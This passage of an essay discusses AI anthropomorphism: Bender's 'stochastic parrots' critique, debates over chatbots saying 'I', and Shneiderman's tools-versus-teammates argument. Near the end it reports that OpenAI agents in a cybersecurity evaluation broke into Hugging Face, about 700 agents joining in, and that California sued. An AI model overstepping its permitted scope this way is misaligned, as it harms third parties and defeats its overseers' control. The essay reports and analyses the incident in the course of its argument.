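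Bender could answer that a formal proof needs no understanding in her sense, since the checker only manipulates symbols. But then manipulating form is enough for some of the hardest intellectual work people have attempted, and it matters much less in practice that a system can do nothing else. Bender and Koller faced a smaller version of this choice over translation. They wrote that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as programs trained on paired texts, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. The alternative was that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender can always reply that a task doesn't require understanding, but each time fewer tasks remain that do.

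The bear example is also less convincing now. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2 in 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. Their advice doesn't strictly refute the thought experiment, because their training includes more than form, but many readers found the argument persuasive because of the octopus's obvious failures.

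Two of the 2021 authors responded to such objections in 2026. Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, replied first, in a March post called *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell argues that a language model is only one part of an AI system. Limiting the original claims to that part protects them, but they no longer explain much about products such as ChatGPT or Claude, which surround the model with search, memory and other software. Anyone who denies that such a product is a speaker now has to show that the other parts don't add understanding either. Salvaggio's timetable is an attempt at this, though a person at a station also learns about the train by reading text.

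Bender replied in May 2026 in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She writes that the phrase "stochastic parrots" describes language models and is not a hypothesis. If so, no benchmark result or proof can refute it, but it also can't be used to predict what AI will be unable to do, as many people have tried to do. A description can still be wrong, and whether a model contains a picture of the world, which the phrase denies, is a question of fact.

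Bender also allows that models trained on images together with text may understand in a very thin sense. This is consistent with what she and Koller wrote in 2020 about photographs, and it seems right to me as a reading of their argument—

though it gives up the sharp line between systems that understand and systems that don't. Most leading chatbots now accept images, so the dispute becomes one about how much they understand.

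### From the illusion to dehumanization

Bender's case against AI personhood relies less on these disputed claims about models. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna present AI as a con, and in her encyclopedia article Bender describes how the con works. Imitating language creates the illusion of a thinking entity. Companies can then market the system as nearly ready for work in many fields, and because they call very different technologies "AI", the chatbot's apparent intelligence makes the others look better too.

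The illusion also hides human workers. Microworkers label training data, and other workers secretly do jobs that are supposedly automatic. Workers in India, for example, handled purchases in Amazon's "just walk out" shops. Bender and Hanna say that "AI is always people". Someone who treats the machine as a person gives it credit for these workers' labor.

The illusion of a speaker also hides responsibility. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, which he said would avoid corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions are purely mechanical, ordinary automation can make them. If they require judgment, which she thinks far more likely, elected officials are avoiding a duty. This objection would hold even if Diella understood every word of the bids, because voters can't remove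 a chatbot from office and a court can't make it pay damages.

*Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (Bender, 2024) adds that describing machines as people lowers the standing of people. Bender defines dehumanization as failing to perceive someone as fully human, acting in ways that express or imply this, or experiencing such treatment. Birhane and van Dijk made a similar charge about lists that put robots beside oppressed people, but Bender's main target is the comparison between brains and computers. Likening a computer to a brain also likens the brain to a computer, which gives a poorer picture of the mind. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". People now ask Bender how they can know that she isn't one, and she refuses to talk to anyone who won't take her humanity as a starting point. The refusal is understandable, but she and Koller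 had already answered the question by arguing that people use words to convey intentions about a world they share.

In one of her examples, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared language models to Deafblind people in 2021 to argue that concepts don't depend on any particular sense. Bender objects that this uses people's disability as grounds for likening them to something plainly not human. In a 2026 lecture on the same theme, she points to a comment in *Nature* that still uses the argument. Agüera y Arcas could reply that sharing one feature with a machine doesn't make anyone less human. A more basic flaw in the comparison is that Deafblind children learn language through touch and other people, and a model trained only on text has neither.

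Experiments can test whether humanlike machines lower people's view of one another. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when people saw social and emotional abilities in AI agents, they attributed more mind to the agents and less humanness to people, and were more willing to mistreat other people. The effect weakened when the agents seemed to have only cognitive abilities. This supports Bender's worry about artificial companions more than her worry about words like "reasoning".

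### Changing the words

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want everyone, including journalists and researchers, to stop using words that make software sound human. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976. He advised programmers to name a piece of code "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something. Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system to do, and in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) they offer replacements for humanizing terms.

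One of their examples is "ChatGPT assisted students", which they change to "the students used ChatGPT". The change makes the students, rather than the software, the ones who act, and it no longer assumes that the software helped them.

Bender and Inie object to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts, because software doesn't perceive anything and so can't perceive things that aren't there. Their replacement, "undesirable output", is too vague. It could also describe a rude answer, and a lawyer given an invented court case needs to know that the case is false. "False output" would make this clear without the anthropomorphism. Some of their other suggestions are openly polemical. They would call an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like the ugly acronym, but "unverified" is wrong when a proof checker has verified the result.

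Bender and Inie also write that anthropomorphic language promotes misplaced trust, but their own earlier survey gives this only limited support. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems, randomly assigning them to humanlike or more neutral wording. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in humanlike terms. The type of product, combined with the kind of humanlike wording, seemed to matter more. The survey measured what people said about products they had only read about, so it can't rule out that such language leads to over-reliance in use.

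There is more evidence for the effects of humanlike design than for those of humanlike description. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reviews studies in which names, faces and conversational styles increased trust, including a meta-analysis of research on robots. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that the effects on trust and engagement vary around the world. Users' comments in that study suggest that they respond to how a chatbot writes and builds rapport, rather than to an illusion of sentience. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that critics of humanlike design have generally not measured its effects.

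If a chatbot's design affects people's trust more than descriptions of it do, careful journalists have limited influence, since companies decide whether a chatbot says "I". Responsibility is a stronger reason for rewording, because "the students used ChatGPT" is the more accurate sentence whether or not it changes anyone's trust.

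## The argument for designing tools and not teammates

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, directs his criticism at designers. He argues that machines work better, and leave people in charge, when designers stop modelling them on people. His argument doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness or meaning, and much of it can be tested. Some of it has held up poorly since chatbots and AI agents became popular.

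### The debates with Pattie Maes

Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab twice in early 1997, and a magazine published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). He defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for software in which users point at visible objects, act on them in small reversible steps and see the result at once. His FilmFinder program, for example, plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity, and when users moved sliders to filter them, the display changed within a tenth of a second.

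Maes wanted software agents, programs that learn a user's interests, take the initiative and keep working while the user does something else. One of hers, Kasbah, traded second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, lower the price only near the end of two months, and never go below $9, and it would haggle on the student's behalf. Maes thought people would have to delegate, because the web was too big and changeable to put on a screen and most new users had no training. She also thought people don't want to do some jobs themselves, and said she wouldn't repair her own car however good the interface was.

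Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for what they do with a computer if they could understand and predict it, and he feared that talk of intelligent agents would let them avoid that responsibility. Maes agreed that people should be responsible for their agents, but didn't see why agents raised this problem more than other software did.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that most agents had no face and held no conversations, that users must be able to bypass them, and that she worked on tasks where mistakes did little harm. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt under the surface, as a car engine adjusts to temperature, so long as the accelerator still does what the driver expects.

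Maes had also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. During the debate, an acquaintance took pictures with it, and nearly all of them were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put some of the blame on himself for not explaining the camera, some on the photographer, and perhaps some on the manufacturer. That seems fair, but it shows that calling something a tool doesn't settle who is responsible when it goes wrong.

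### Automation and control as separate scales

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer autonomy. On such a scale, more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a device can score high on both.

| | Low or modest automation | High automation |
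|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano, 1980 car | Phone camera, the self-driving car he hopes for by 2040 |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker, 2020 self-driving car |

A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and corrects for shaky hands. The user still decides what to photograph, sees the picture before taking it, and can tap the screen to move the focus. Shneiderman usually wants designs like this, which automate much of the work and leave the user in control. He makes exceptions for activities like playing the piano, which people enjoy doing themselves, and for devices like airbags, which have to inflate too quickly for anyone to approve it.

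Shneiderman argues that both automation and human control can go too far. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention the software, and the pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why a self-cleaning oven locks its door above 600°F.

The pumps that give hospital patients pain relief show how the scheme guides design. A drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient no control. A pump that set doses based on body sensors would be more automated, but sensors can't measure pain. A trigger lets patients request a dose when they need one, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient keeps the trigger, software works out a safe dose, and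 hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control center.

Both scores can be high because they concern different decisions. The photographer chooses the picture while the camera sets the aperture. Maes meant much the same when she said she didn't mind giving up control over the details. The framework doesn't specify which decisions are details, though, and Shneiderman acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. This hardly matters with a camera, but when an AI agent writes a program, a choice that looked like a detail can turn out to determine what the program does.

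### Four pairs of metaphors

In his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman takes four metaphors that guide AI research and sets another beside each. Designers who think of intelligent agents should think of supertools, such as map apps or the Bloomberg Terminals on financial traders' desks. The alternative to a teammate is a tele-bot, a device that a person operates from a distance, like the da Vinci surgical robot. Against assured autonomy, the aim of proving a system safe enough to run by itself, he sets the control center, where dozens of people operate NASA's Mars rovers. And instead of social robots he wants active appliances. Rather than a robot that clears the dinner table, Shneiderman suggested in a 2021 essay, why not build a small dishwasher into the table? (An older person who can't lift the plates might still prefer the robot.)

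Shneiderman doesn't reject the first metaphor of each pair entirely. In an excerpt from the book in *Hitting the Books*, he recommends borrowing proven features from teammate designs. He addresses his advice to the people who build computers and doesn't object to users who call theirs teammates.

One argument for designing tools is that people and computers differ in kind. Computers have huge databases and superhuman sensors, and a designer who makes them imitate a human colleague may waste these strengths. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text descriptions of what its camera saw, when a photograph would have given them more information faster. This argument is about performance, so it would hold even if the robot were conscious.

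Shneiderman also treats creativity as something only people have, and this part of his argument has aged worst. He points out that scientific papers always have human authors, even when those authors use powerful computers. But authorship is a convention for assigning credit, so it is weak evidence of who did the work when, for example, a mathematician finds a proof with an AI system.

Shneiderman also argues that computers are never legally or morally liable, so a person or company has to be. He approves of the US Air Force's change from calling drones "unmanned" to calling them "remotely piloted", which makes clear that somebody is flying them. Responsibility is also a reason to make tools predictable, since it is hard to answer for something you couldn't anticipate. In the 1997 debate he gave a practical reason too, saying that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch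 off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even when it could have helped.

Finally, he says, humanlike machines keep failing as products. Examples include Tillie the All-Time Teller, a smiling blonde whose portrait some banks put on their cash machines in the 1970s, and Microsoft's playful Bob interface from the 1990s. The psychologist Clifford Nass showed that people respond socially to computers. Shneiderman calls it "Nass's fallacy" to conclude that computers should therefore be social. Nass later wrote, with Victoria Groom, that robots fail as teammates because they raise expectations they can't meet.

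This is now his weakest argument. In 1997 he also listed natural-language interfaces among the failures, but by 2025 chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. Shneiderman can rightly reply that popular products may still be bad for people, but by the same reasoning Tillie's unpopularity doesn't prove much either.

### Whether a chatbot should say "I"

The journalist Kashmir Hill's young daughter once asked ChatGPT what its favorite food was. It chose pizza, and one reason it gave was that pizza is perfect for sharing with friends. Claude and Gemini began their answers to the same question by saying that they had no experience of food. Hill asked Shneiderman about such behavior for her New York Times article *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?* (2025). He found it entertaining but called it "a deceit". In 2023 he had objected to a refusal in which ChatGPT apologized and wrote that "I" couldn't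 help. He proposed a sentence explaining that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. Unlike Bender and Inie's rewordings, which are meant for people who write about chatbots, this one would change the chatbot's own output, and it names the company.

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, told Hill that "I" is just how anything that speaks refers to itself. Models learn from text by and about humans, so they have a better model of being human than of being a tool. She also sees a risk in making Claude more like a tool, because tools don't object when something shouldn't be built.

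Some tools do refuse, however. Shneiderman's examples include the oven door, the pain pump and cars that won't start until the driver passes a breath test. These devices can't refuse something their designers never thought of. A chatbot receives requests nobody foresaw, so Askell is right that it needs something like judgment. That doesn't mean it needs a first-person voice to report the result. It could reply, "This request looks dangerous, for the following reasons," though that would sound rather stiff.

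A chatbot's false claims about itself may be a bigger problem than its use of "I". "I can't open that file" misleads hardly anyone, but a chatbot's claim to enjoy pizza with friends is false with or without the pronoun. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, told Hill that the trouble with chatbots is that they perform empathy. She made the point again in an October 2026 WIRED interview, which MIT News lists as *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn't Get to Say 'I' or 'Me'*.

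Other designers would change more than the wording. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) note that chatbots borrow the layout of messaging apps, with turn-taking and blinking dots that suggest somebody is thinking. They would use the pause before an answer to show where it comes from, including the data, human labor and energy behind it. They also describe a music generator in the form of a boombox, which composes to suit a person's dancing. People are unlikely to mistake it for a friend. Their proposals are speculative, and they want some friction in the interface to make users think, whereas Shneiderman wants it to run smoothly. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) also calls for a stronger focus on AI that people don't operate through conversation.

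Companies have a commercial reason to resist this argument. Lionel Robert, who studies robots at the University of Michigan, told Hill that a firm selling a robot that tells jokes will outcompete one selling a plain robot. He considers users' dependence a problem but also "good for business".

### Teammates that aren't human

Researchers who study human-AI teaming think Shneiderman has misread the word "teammate". In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, a review of the dispute, McCarthy (2024) names Mica Endsley and Nancy Cooke as prominent supporters of the teammate view, and reports the complaint that critics confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A teammate of humans only has to cooperate on a task in which each side depends on the other, and doesn't have to resemble or match a person.

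Dogs are a good example of nonhuman teammates. They find bombs, drugs and missing people alongside handlers who don't expect them to behave like colleagues. They contribute a sense of smell that no human has, so the comparison fits Shneiderman's point about distinctive capabilities. It even keeps responsibility with people, as he wants, because dogs aren't held legally responsible. But a handler can usually predict what a trained dog will do, and can draw on thousands of years of other people's experience with dogs. McCarthy also goes further than the comparison requires by expecting AI systems to need the same kinds of team skills as people.

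These researchers also say that cameras and surgical robots are too simple to test the argument. A camera doesn't diagnose a fault or revise a plan halfway through. This seems right to me as far as the examples go,

though it leaves open whether harder tasks call for a teammate or for a better control room. McCarthy describes a 2019 study in which chemists predicted the results of experiments correctly about 66 percent of the time and an algorithm about 72 percent. When the chemists' intuition guided the algorithm's choice of data, accuracy rose to about 76 percent. The gain came from how they divided the work, and someone who thinks of the algorithm as a supertool can claim it as easily as someone who calls it a teammate.

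Some people who share Shneiderman's aims see room for a compromise. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI as "tool + collaborator" and accepts teaming if humans keep the leadership and the final authority. This condition is weaker than Shneiderman's, because a manager can have final authority over a thousand decisions a day without understanding any of them. Shneiderman also wants the person to be able to foresee what the machine will do, and the real disagreement is about this requirement rather than what to call AI.

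The kin proposals fit neither the tool side nor the teammate side. Kite doesn't ask for machines that chat or have faces, so the complaints about deceit and failed products don't apply to Kite's argument. A camera could be kin in Kite's sense, and its builders would owe more than Shneiderman asks of them, including repairs to the land that supplied the minerals. Kite and Shneiderman disagree about whom the machine is for. Shneiderman told Hill that good technology is "all about being a tool for you", while Lewis and colleagues objected to treating AI as a mere tool.

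### What the experiments can measure

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the best-known experiment on AI as a teammate, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, either alone or in pairs of one commercial specialist and one researcher. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use a chatbot based on GPT-4. Judges rated proposals from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than those from individuals without AI. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than that same baseline, enough to lift an average proposal above roughly 64 percent of those from unaided individuals. Pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher.

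So one person with a chatbot did about as well as two people without one. The chatbot also did some of what a colleague from another department does. Researchers working without it tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but that difference largely disappeared among people who used it. Users also reported more positive feelings about the work.

These results don't show that "teammate" is the better metaphor. Everyone with AI used the same kind of chatbot, and no group had a version designed as a supertool. Tools such as bulldozers also let one person do the work of several. The participants spent a day on early proposals, so the results provide little evidence about long projects or what happens when the software makes a serious mistake.

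Whether AI helps also depends on the task. Tong reports a meta-analysis in which people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone at judgments and decisions, but gained from the combination when creating content. This is awkward for both camps, because a decision can get worse whether a person is kept in control of it or teamed with the software.

To test the label alone, researchers would have to give two groups identical software and tell one that it was a tool and the other that it was a teammate. The 2024 survey by Inie and colleagues varied the wording in a similar way, but its participants only read about products. Even a clear result would apply only to users, and Shneiderman doesn't mind how users talk about machines. He claims that the metaphor leads *designers* to build worse machines. To test that, researchers would have to give teams of designers different metaphors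 and compare what they built. Neither kind of experiment could show who should be held responsible for the harm a machine does.

### The forecast and the recommendation

In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman predicted that future technologies were more likely to be supertools and active appliances than teammates, partners and collaborators. He expected Bloomberg Terminals and the control rooms for NASA's rovers to be the prototypes.

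The agents of late 2026 look much more like what Maes described. People give them a goal and then do something else. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents spent 88 hours finding OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody previewed each step the way a photographer previews a picture. But "teammate" isn't quite the word for 10,000 programs either, and anyone supervising them would need something like a control center.

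The essay was therefore largely wrong about where the most advanced systems were heading. Its recommendation could still be right, because people can build things that they shouldn't. But following his advice would now mean giving up more. In 1997 he could say that users lost little by keeping control, whereas requiring a person to approve every step would now rule out much of what agents are good for.

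Shneiderman's framework allows some machines, such as airbags and pacemakers, to act without approval. It requires extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring for these machines, and mostly limits them to tasks that engineers understand well. AI agents also often act too fast for a person to follow, but they do so on open-ended tasks where nobody knows in advance what they will try, which is dangerous by Shneiderman's standards.

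In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Shneiderman has long wanted every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder so that investigators can investigate incidents like this one.

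On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state is suing the company, which Shneiderman, like Birhane and van Dijk, would hold responsible. California could have sued no matter what OpenAI called its agents, so the case doesn't show that metaphors matter. But it raises a difficulty for the link Shneiderman draws between responsibility and prediction. His account fits easily if OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. If it couldn't, somebody still has to answer for the damage, and people will have to decide whether a company may release agents whose behavior it can't predict.
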